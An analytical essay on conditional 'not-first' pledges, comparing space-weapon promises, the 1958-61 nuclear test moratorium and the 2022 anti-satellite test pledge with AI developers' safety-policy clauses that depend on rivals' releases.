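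The United States is also developing space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. Meink said that these had gone from first contract to flight-ready hardware in less than a year. The interceptors do not breach a not-first rule while they stay on the ground. Once in orbit, they would be much easier to classify as weapons than Cosmos 2543, because their stated purpose is to destroy missiles.

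Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's Foreign Ministry, responded to the announcement by saying that American officials had confirmed for the first time that they had weapons based in space, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026) reports that she also called accusations that Moscow was developing anti-satellite weapons "absurd". That denial is hard to believe, because Russia destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile in 2021. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said that Russia would double-check the situation and that it had long promoted a UN resolution against putting any weapons in orbit, according to the television channel Moskva 24.

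Neither of them seems to have said that Russia was now free to place weapons. In October Russia was still asking UN members for legal commitments not to. On 1 December President Donald Trump said that the United States was testing weapons in space, and Zakharova responded three days later by calling for pressure on Washington to negotiate, RIA Novosti reported.

China has made no not-first pledge, but its satellites matter because a Chinese weapon in orbit would release Russia from its pledge just as an American one would. In January 2022 a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it into a higher orbit. This was useful cleanup, but Shijian-21 could presumably do the same to someone else's working satellite. More recent reports of a possible new Chinese space weapon contain too little detail to date any placement in orbit.

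### One satellite under three tests

Whether a satellite like Shijian-21 is a weapon depends on whether weapons are defined by design, capability or use. Suppose two states, A and B, have each promised not to be the first to place a weapon in space. In 2030 A launches Heron, a satellite with cameras, a gripping arm and enough fuel to ram another satellite. A built it to inspect and repair its own spacecraft. In 2031 B launches Kestrel, which it built to jam other satellites, but leaves the jammer switched off. In 2032 A's armed forces take control of Heron and use its arm to break an antenna on one of B's satellites.

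| Test | When Heron becomes a weapon | Who was first |
|---|---|---|
| Design: did its makers intend it to do harm? | Not at launch; perhaps in 2032, if new orders count as converting it | B, with Kestrel in 2031 |
| Capability: could it do harm? | 2030, at launch | A, with Heron in 2030 |
| Use: has anyone done harm with it? | 2032, when it breaks the antenna | A, with Heron in 2032 |

Under the design test, B broke its promise in 2031, which released A from its own before A turned Heron into a weapon. Under the capability test, A broke its promise in 2030, so B did not violate the pledge by launching Kestrel. Under the use test, B could keep any number of idle jammers in orbit, and A broke its promise only when it damaged the antenna. The attack might be illegal for other reasons under any of the tests, but the pledge concerns only who was first to place a weapon in orbit.

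The design test, which the PPWT uses, comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "weapon", but it is the hardest for outsiders to apply. The capability test needs less information, but it would cover any satellite that can steer towards another, since it could probably ram it. Under this test, the United States might have been placing a weapon in orbit in 2007, when its Orbital Express experiment used a robotic arm to capture a companion satellite. Almost no state would keep for long a pledge that ruled out repair experiments like this one.

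Outsiders can more easily see whether a weapon has been used, but only after an attack, when a promise about placement has already failed. They may also disagree about what counts as use. Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) reports that on 18 October 2026 a Russian inspector satellite came exceptionally close to a spacecraft of ICEYE, a Finnish-American company that gives Ukraine's armed forces images of Russian military sites. Livingstone's *'The West can't stop me'* (2026) reports that Washington accused Moscow of doing this deliberately. The satellite became a weapon that day if a threatening approach counts as use, but not if use requires damage.

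The same ambiguity applies to the projectile that Cosmos 2543 released in 2020. The satellite could have done harm if Russia was able to aim the projectile, and it was probably designed to do harm. Whether Russia *used* it as a weapon depends on whether a test that hit nothing counts as use.

### What would show that Russia broke its pledge

Anyone accusing Russia of breaking its pledge would have to prove that it placed a weapon in orbit and that no other state had done so earlier. It is unclear how far back to look for earlier weapons, because the Soviet Union tested an exploding satellite before Andropov's promise, and that satellite was a weapon by design, capability and use. The 2004 pledge, like Andropov's promise, makes sense only if those tests do not count, either because only weapons placed in orbit since 2004 matter or because weapons that have since left orbit are ignored.

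The best evidence for the first fact would be design documents, test records, an official admission like Meink's, or insider testimony like Vanunu's about Dimona. Close photographs of Cosmos 2543 might show a launching tube, but could not by themselves show what it was for. A later test in which a similar projectile hit a target would be strong evidence about the design, because inspecting a satellite does not require hitting it. A nuclear warhead would be harder to find once in orbit, so inspectors would do best to examine the satellite before launch.

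Russia has just made such evidence scarcer by telling the United Nations that it would no longer report its military satellites, in breach of a fifty-year-old agreement (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). Radars and telescopes can still follow the satellites. But the American case against both Cosmos 2543 and Cosmos 2553 relied on comparing each satellite's stated purpose with what it did, and outsiders cannot make that comparison if Russia says nothing.

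The second fact may be harder for the United States to establish because of its own secrecy. If it put its first weapon in orbit in 2018, Russia's Cosmos 2543 may not have been the first weapon there. If it did so in 2024, Russia was probably first, unless China had gone earlier. The United States could settle its part of the chronology by publishing a launch date, which Meink declined to give.

States are unlikely to agree on a procedure for any of this soon. A second year of high-level UN talks on preventing conflict in space ended in Geneva in late 2026 having achieved very little, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, said the opposing governments seemed to live in two different worlds.

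The public evidence therefore supports a suspicion that Russia broke its pledge by 2019 but does not prove it. The answer may no longer matter much in practice, because Russia has either broken its pledge already or, if the United States was first, is free to follow. Russia could reject both conclusions only by arguing that neither country's satellites are weapons, which would be difficult now that Meink has used the word. According to Meduza's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed a space weapon* (2026), Samson said on the day Meink spoke that the United States would now have to accept China and Russia deploying space weapons too.

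## Two pledges with observable triggers: nuclear testing and anti-satellite tests

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device after promising not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. Nobody disputed that the explosion had happened, whereas governments still argue about whether Israel has introduced a weapon and whether Russia has placed one. Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion, which is why Rabin's reading of "introduce", a test plus a public declaration, was at least easier to check than Warnke's. The Soviet promise still led to a quarrel over whose tests counted. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out another visible act, destroying satellites in missile tests, but that pledge restricts very little else.

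### How three powers stopped testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people in many countries grew afraid of the radioactive fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Soviet Union put Washington under pressure by announcing in March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of test-ban talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. All three powers then hurried through more tests in September and October.

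The three countries stopped testing at different times. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and a week later Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained that the Soviet Union was still testing. After that, none of the three openly tested for almost three years.

No treaty governed this pause. Each government made its own promise and revised it as the talks continued. In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halts to the end of the year. On 28 August the Soviet Union went further, resolving not to resume nuclear explosions "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons", according to *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Only a Western resumption would make it "free of this pledge".

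This is a nearly pure not-first pledge. All three powers had already tested many times, so a promise not to be the first to test would have restrained none of them. The word "resume" solved this by limiting the pledge to tests after the pause. Time magazine saw the difficulty for Washington, which now had to either continue its own halt or take the blame for resuming first.

Eisenhower did not make a matching promise. On 29 December 1959 he announced that the American moratorium would expire in two days and that the United States considered itself free to test again (Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). He promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and said that American laboratories would continue their weapons research and experiments.

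The United States nevertheless did not test for another twenty months. One reason was probably the expected political backlash, which American intelligence agencies tried to estimate in January 1961. Their paper, the Office of the Historian's *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (1961), predicted severe criticism in many countries and probable anti-American demonstrations in Japan. The agencies thought testing underground, without fallout, would do little to calm people. The Joint Staff's intelligence director dissented from the whole estimate and thought it gave far too much weight to "world opinion".

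India had already taken a position that supported the agencies' view. In a July 1961 memorandum, it held that any state resuming tests would be "primarily responsible" for the consequences (quoted in Stevenson 1961, *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*). Governments could assign blame because they expected to know who had resumed. The United States therefore had a reason to wait even though it had kept its freedom to test.

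### Did a French bomb count?

France was preparing its first nuclear test in the Sahara when the Soviet Union made its promise. French officials said the next day that the Soviet decision did not oblige France to cancel the test (The Press, *French Bomb*, 1959). France exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961.

The wording of the Soviet pledge is ambiguous about whether the French tests released Moscow from it. "The Western Powers" would ordinarily include France, a NATO member, but France had not tested before and so could not "resume" testing. The same statement also offered to sign a permanent test ban at once "with the American and British Governments", which suggests that its drafters were thinking of those two countries. If France counted, the pledge ended in February 1960. If it did not, the pledge was still in force in September 1961.

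Moscow Radio and the Soviet government newspaper criticised the fourth French test, but the Soviet delegate in Geneva did not mention it at first, according to Papers Past's *A-Test by France*. Three weeks later the delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, threatened to leave the talks and said that more tests by France or any other NATO power might oblige the Soviet Union to resume its own. He accused the United States and Britain of encouraging France and benefiting from the results. Both delegations denied helping France or receiving data from it (The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961)).

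Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, repeated the accusation that September, claiming that the results of any NATO power's tests went into a common "pool", according to a chronology in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. Such sharing would be a reasonable ground for counting an ally's tests. A state makes its restraint conditional because it fears falling behind, and an ally's data can help a rival almost as much as a test of its own. But Khrushchev needed evidence that France was sharing its data, and neither he nor Tsarapkin seems to have produced any.

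The Soviet Union could more easily show that Washington had made little effort to stop France. The United States had voted against a UN resolution asking France to give up its first test. ICAAD's *French Sahara Tests* (1959), a briefing paper for one of Eisenhower's press conferences, suggested that he answer questions about this by pointing to American efforts in Geneva. But refusing to restrain an ally is different from testing through it, and the 1959 pledge mentioned neither.

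Tsarapkin's warning also concerned *further* French tests. The American delegate Charles Stelle pointed out in September that France had not tested since the warning. The Soviet Union therefore resumed testing before anyone had met the condition it had set in May. It could have argued that the first French test had ended its pledge in 1960, but it had behaved as if the pledge remained in force until it resumed testing.

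It was also slightly unclear what the pledge covered. The United States was considering nuclear explosions for peaceful engineering and for research on detecting tests, neither of which is obviously a weapon test. According to the January estimate, the Soviet Union held that an American explosion of any type would free it to test. That condition was broader than the August 1959 wording but easier to apply, because an explosion is much easier to detect than its purpose.

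### What outsiders could detect

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. According to Burr and Montford, the scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, a small fraction of the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three powers never built the network. Their negotiators could not agree on who would staff the posts, or on when inspectors could visit a site to find out whether a tremor had been an earthquake or a bomb.

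Even with the network, some underground tests would probably have escaped detection. According to a United Nations record, a Western delegate later told a disarmament committee that the West could not know whether the Soviet Union had stopped testing after 1958, as it claimed. He thought the Soviet Union could tell whether the United States and Britain had stopped, because they were open societies. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies still considered secret Soviet tests possible.

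A nuclear test was therefore a clear trigger in the atmosphere but a doubtful one underground. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, tried to use this difference days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, when they offered it a ban on atmospheric tests only. *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* said that existing means of detection were adequate to monitor such a ban. Khrushchev called the offer a "dishonest deal" that would let the West improve its weapons through underground tests.

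He accepted a similar bargain in August 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because the United States and Britain wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1968). The three governments chose a ban they could check without inspectors. It ended their atmospheric testing, but the arms race continued through underground tests, which Burr and Montford note then became routine.

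### Preparing while others waited

Moscow announced on the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first device of the new series two days later. The White House replied about two hours after the announcement, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Its reply, the *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests* (American Presidency Project, 1961), accused the Soviet government of creating a crisis over Berlin and using it as a pretext for the tests.

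A week later, American intelligence agencies gave a fuller explanation in the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They listed Soviet technical reasons for testing, especially work on missile defences, and a wish to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. They also thought that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing soon, which would have let the Soviet Union test while Washington took the blame. By July or August an American resumption no longer looked likely, and Moscow probably decided in late July to resume first.

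If the agencies were right, the pledge delayed Soviet testing for some months because Soviet leaders preferred to test second, but they tested once their military and political reasons were strong enough. Soviet records would be better evidence than an adversary's estimate written within days of the event. Still, the estimate is consistent with Tsarapkin's attempt in May to make any further French test an excuse for Soviet testing.

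The same agencies reported that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months. The British Foreign Office, quoted in Papers Past, reached a similar conclusion based on how long such tests take to arrange. These preparations did not break the Soviet pledge, which covered only explosions, and Eisenhower had openly kept the American laboratories at work. But the Americans felt the Soviet Union had used the talks to keep them idle while it got ready.

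Kennedy made this complaint in a televised address on 2 March 1962 (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He said that the Soviet Union had carried out more than forty tests in two months. The United States had begun underground tests by mid-September but would not be ready to test in the atmosphere until late April, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

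Some people had suggested that the United States could accept another pause if it stayed constantly ready to test. Kennedy replied that his government had examined the idea and found it impossible. He said that leading scientists in a free society would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stand by indefinitely in case another country broke its word. Kennedy was defending his own decision to test, so he had reason to make the alternative look hopeless. Even so, his argument explains why a pause may weaken one side more than the other, since a government that can order its scientists to wait loses less readiness than one whose scientists can leave.

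The loss of trust lasted longer than the Berlin crisis. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded that the United States had refused every informal halt to underground testing since 1961. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the three powers had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the pause. The pause had probably only postponed some of the 1961 and 1962 tests.

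The moratorium brought almost three years without an open test by the three powers, and its clear trigger let everyone see who ended it. But it didn't stop France, which had made no promise, from testing, or prevent the preparations that made its collapse so abrupt.

### A promise not to destroy satellites

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile from its Nudol system, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing* reports an early count of more than 1,500 pieces of debris. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* puts the number of trackable pieces above 1,800. In June 2022 the station had to change course to avoid some of the debris. A Chinese test in 2007 had created over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 of them were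 still in orbit eighteen years later.

The United States responded on 18 April 2022 by committing "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests (quoted in Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). A direct-ascent missile climbs to its target without first entering orbit. The pledge covers only destructive tests, so it does not rule out wartime attacks or tests in which the missile is meant to miss.

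The anti-satellite pledge covers an act rather than a kind of weapon, so nobody has to find out what a missile or satellite was built for. Other states can track the debris, and Secure World Foundation notes that they can immediately tell who destroyed the satellite, which they can't do with jamming or a cyberattack. The focus on acts reflected a wider change in American policy. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies stopped arguing about which space objects were weapons and began to identify responsible and irresponsible behaviour.

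The American commitment is also unconditional, so it would still apply if Russia destroyed another satellite. A not-first pledge would have been worthless because the United States, Russia, China and India had all destroyed satellites already. Washington could have copied the Soviet wording of 1959 and promised not to be the first to *resume*, but then a single test by a rival would have ended the commitment, and someone would have had to decide whose tests counted.

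Such a promise does not protect the country that makes it if rivals keep testing. The United States could accept this because it was giving up little. It had already tested, and Secure World Foundation argues that destroying satellites with missiles has limited military value, partly because the debris endangers everyone's satellites. That argument is weaker for a country that depends less on satellites or has never tested such a missile.

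### The vote, the objection and the record since

On the afternoon of 1 November 2022, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on an American resolution on anti-satellite tests and on Russia's yearly resolution on not being first to place weapons in space. The American text passed by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions, and the Russian one by 123 to 50, with 4 abstentions. The voting record in the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022) shows that all fifty opponents of the Russian text supported the American one. All eighteen states that opposed or abstained on the American text supported the Russian one. About ninety states voted for both, so most governments did not see the two approaches as alternatives.

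The full Assembly adopted the American resolution on 7 December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained (SpacePolicyOnline, *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*). The resolution calls on all states to make the commitment but is not legally binding (Arms Control Association, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022).

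Russia and China objected that the promise leaves states free to possess these missiles and keep developing them. They are right, and even Secure World Foundation, which supports the commitment, says that it does not prevent development or even use in a conflict. States that have already tested keep whatever they learned, so a promise to stop testing may suit them better than it suits latecomers. But the same objection applies at least as well to Russia's own space pledge. It is also weaker if the commitment is judged as a way to prevent debris rather than as disarmament, because a missile in storage creates no debris.

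Canada made the same commitment in May 2022, followed by New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States. None of the 37 had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the three countries besides the United States that had done so had not joined.

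Secure World Foundation was then urging the American government to keep the commitment, which a president can drop by saying so. The government seems to have neither withdrawn nor formally renewed it since, so it probably still stood in 2026. The commitment covers only direct-ascent missiles, so the orbiting weapons that Meink disclosed that September did not breach it. It also would not have covered the projectile that Russia released from Cosmos 2543 in 2020.

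No state seems to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021. That is weak evidence that the commitment works, because such events were already rare. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one satellite, in 2007, 2008, 2019 and 2021 respectively. If such events happened at random at that rate, about four in fifteen years, the chance of none in the next five years would be e^(−4/3), or roughly one in four. The widespread anger at Russia's test may also have discouraged others. Russia and China have not made the commitment, so neither would break it by destroying another satellite, though everyone would know within hours.

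## AI developers' promises tied to what rivals release

The American promise not to destroy satellites applies whatever other countries do, but AI developers have mostly made promises that depend on what their rivals do. According to people who spoke with them, Anthropic's leaders once privately gave something close to a not-first pledge, though the company never published it. Anthropic and its competitors have published rival clauses, which change a developer's duties depending on what its competitors have done. Most set out what the developer may do after a rival has acted.

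### What Anthropic wrote about the first Claude

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, believing that safety research needed the most capable models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes the dilemma this created. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, so a company far behind its rivals could not study them. But a company that built such systems for safety research might also hasten the spread of dangerous technology.

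The document gives one example of restraint. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Some months later, Anthropic began deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". Anthropic therefore let a rival release first, as a not-first pledge would have required.

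However, the passage explains a decision about one model and does not commit Anthropic to treating later models the same way. It also leaves unclear who was ahead. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* tentatively took "smaller" to mean that Claude was still slightly better than anything public. If so, releasing Claude advanced the public frontier, though by less than it would have in 2022.

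In the same document, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. This policy did not restrict product releases. Anthropic also said it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which would allow almost any demonstration as long as the company considered it first.

The clearest promise about the future came from Anthropic, which planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. A model could satisfy that condition and still be the most capable in the world.

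### What other people said they were told

A LessWrong commenter reported recently hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front in capability, to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, where it would intensify the race.

The writer Gwern Branwen later described an October 2022 conversation with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Branwen came away believing that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only its second-best ones and wait for somebody else to make more capable models public. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said that Amodei had told him of a commitment not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

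These accounts describe different promises. In Branwen's version, Anthropic could not release a model even slightly better than the best one available. The word "meaningfully" in Moskovitz's version allowed a small lead. Both versions let Anthropic train any model, but the employee's remark about staying off the front could also have covered unreleased models.

All three accounts are second-hand, and nobody has produced a record of what Amodei said. But they are consistent with each other and with what Anthropic did with the first Claude, so he probably did tell people something like this. Anthropic gave investors a rather different message. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had predicted in a fundraising document that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Anthropic could have trained such models and released only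 weaker ones, but an investor who read that would hardly have expected the company to give up its lead each time.

### The dispute over Claude 3

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that the largest version, Opus, outperformed competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most of the common tests. Some readers on LessWrong and elsewhere thought Anthropic had broken its word, and cited the recollections of Moskovitz and Branwen.

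Anthropic could have argued that the advance was too small to count. It noted under its results table that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4 than the one in the comparison. Under Moskovitz's version of the promise, this defence depends on whether a narrow, disputed lead is "meaningful". Under Branwen's version, even a narrow lead would break the promise, but one would still have to decide which version of GPT-4 to compare and how to prompt it.

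Anthropic could also defend the release of Claude 3 by citing the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had already published. The policy tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic judged that Claude 3 did not need the stronger safeguards. The policy did not restrict models for being ahead of their competitors, so the release complied with everything Anthropic had put in writing on the subject.

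No known Anthropic document contains the reported promise, so the company never specified in public how it would measure the frontier, which competitors counted, whether giving selected customers access counted as a launch, or how it could withdraw the promise. Without those terms, outsiders cannot show that Claude 3 broke the promise. The people who relied on it still have a fair complaint, because if Amodei's plans had changed, nobody outside the company could tell when or why. By June 2024, when Anthropic advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as better than competing models, it was clearly no longer avoiding the lead.

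Amodei has since defended being at the frontier. In October 2026 he answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, in a post that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and so puts pressure on others to match it. He said he had "learned repeatedly" that this works much better from the frontier. His wording suggests that experience strengthened his view, which may be how a company that once talked of holding back came to value leading.

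In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The same worry lay behind the reported undertaking. Amodei now treats it as a tension to manage case by case, and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

### What OpenAI may do after a rival's release

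OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, contains the most detailed clause on rivals' releases. The April 2025 version requires safeguards once a model reaches High or Critical capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If another developer releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

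Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival's action, it must rigorously confirm that the action has changed the risks and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

These conditions are stricter than the military pledges in one respect. Once a rival has placed a weapon in space, a state that made Russia's pledge may place as many as it likes, whereas OpenAI would still have to meet a minimum standard. But the rival sets that minimum. Suppose safeguards can be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI requires 80, and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 30. OpenAI could then go down to 31 if it thought the extra risk was small. Any other developer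 with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful capable developer would determine the standard for all of them.

The test of overall risk may not prevent this, because each developer judges its decision against a world where some of the damage has already been done. If the careless release has given an attacker a 50 per cent chance of success, another poorly protected model might raise that chance by only two percentage points. A developer could reasonably call that increase too small to matter. If five developers reasoned this way and their contributions added up, the chance would rise to 60 per cent.

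The clause gives no relief to a developer that reaches a level before anyone else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI has some reason to want relief in such cases, because a competitor that released a similar model without OpenAI's new monitoring could serve customers more cheaply. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause, which dates from April 2025, may have changed.

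### Other developers' clauses

Anthropic had a similar provision before OpenAI did. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it replaced this with a condition that was much easier to meet. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

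Changing the condition from a rogue state to any developer made it far more likely to be met, because a commercial competitor could now meet it. A rival could also trigger the clause when it was only about to pass the threshold, so Anthropic would have had to judge what was happening inside another company on whatever evidence it could get.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes the condition more general. Its February 2025 version says that some protections are worth much less to society if only one company adopts them, and presents these as recommendations for the whole industry. Whether Google DeepMind follows them may depend on whether other developers do. For some protections the reasoning is sound, since securing one company's model against theft does little good if a thief can take an equally dangerous one from another company. But a rival can release Google DeepMind from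 such a commitment without doing anything new, just by continuing to do too little.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has a similar effect through a definition. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic outcomes if it could not reduce the risk. Whether a model does so "uniquely" depends on what people can already obtain. If a competitor's public model offered the same help, Meta's would no longer be unique, and this reason to stop would disappear without Meta formally deciding to relax its rules.

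These clauses resemble a not-first pledge only in letting a developer act once a rival has done so. They allow a developer to be the first to release the world's most capable model if its safeguards are good enough. A rival's conduct matters only as a reason for accepting weaker safeguards.

An older promise by OpenAI works the other way round, because a rival's progress would add to OpenAI's duties. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical condition. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival shared its values, and by 2026 the condition about timing had become much easier to meet than the one about values.

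### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whether or not its competitors paused too. Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed that promise. Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give sufficient assurance about the risks.

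The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company commits mainly to openness, including regular reports on its models' risks and published safety goals. It moved many of the stricter safeguards to its recommendations for the industry.

In an interview with Time magazine about the change, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that it would help nobody for the company to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Time also reported that Anthropic had retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

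This promise is closer to a not-first pledge than the other rival clauses are, because it restrains the leading developer only until a competitor catches up. The trigger is the competitor's position rather than a particular release, which is hard to observe because a competitor may have caught up with a model that only its own staff can use. Anthropic's leaders also decide for themselves whether the company is ahead and how large a risk must be to count as significant.

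A promise that binds only a clear leader is also weak in a close race. If two developers are level and both consider the next step dangerous, a not-first pledge would stop each from releasing the next model before the other. The leader-only promise would bind neither, even though evenly matched companies are probably under more pressure to hurry than one that is well ahead.

Amodei defended the revision in October as necessary for flexibility. He gave the same reason for a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin had criticised for placing no binding limits on internal use. This defence has some merit, since a company that wrote its rules in 2023 could not have known which tests and safeguards would be practical three years later. But Anthropic could have replaced unworkable safeguards with better ones and kept the promise to stop if they failed. Kaplan said Anthropic dropped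 that promise because of competition, which has little to do with whether the old safeguards were well designed.

Amodei has since written, in his November essay, that he believes AI can be built safely, adding in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would then depend on the company's leaders changing their minds about whether AI can be built safely, not on what competitors do. That is a much higher bar than failing to show that one particular model is safe.

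### Why the companies want conditional duties

The usual explanation is that a developer slowing down alone loses ground without making anyone safer. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies said that "intense competitive pressure" discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace frontier AI development as a whole, but did not ask their employers to slow down immediately.

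Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its standard name, a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Suppose two developers each earn 3 units a month while both hold back their new models, and 1 unit a month once both have released them. While only one has released, it earns 4 units a month and the other earns nothing. If each has to choose once and for all, both release.

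A conditional promise can remove the incentive to release first if the other side is able to respond in time. Under mutual restraint, each developer earns 3 a month, or 36 over twelve months. If one releases at once and its rival follows after *k* months, the first earns 4 a month while alone and 1 a month afterward, for a total of 4*k* + (12 − *k*), or 12 + 3*k*. This exceeds 36 only if *k* is greater than 8. With these figures, nobody gains by going first if a rival can follow within eight months. But if a developer can use its lead to build the next model sooner, each month alone is worth more than 4, and it may be tempted to release first even if its rival would follow soon after.

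The figures are invented, but they illustrate that the published clauses lack a promise to wait until a rival goes first. Without it, a promise to follow does not discourage the rival from going first. A developer whose policy allows it to lower its safeguards after a rival's release has protected itself against being undercut, but has offered the rival no restraint in return.

Developers may have avoided complete pledges partly because of the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, but says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is presumably one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals about what they will sell. A company can refer to competitors' behaviour in its own policy without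 negotiating with them.

Amodei gives other reasons for not stopping alone. He considers a general pause impossible and undesirable, because of the benefits of AI and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first. This is a serious argument against an indefinite halt, but a much weaker one against waiting a few weeks or months for a competitor in the same country. Such a wait would sacrifice few of the benefits and might not change the order in which countries reach a given capability.

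### What critics say

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by running a race to the top, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He argues that this is a poor exchange if the safety standards at the "top" are still inadequate. He adds that a company can lead by example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works without the lead, but less powerfully.

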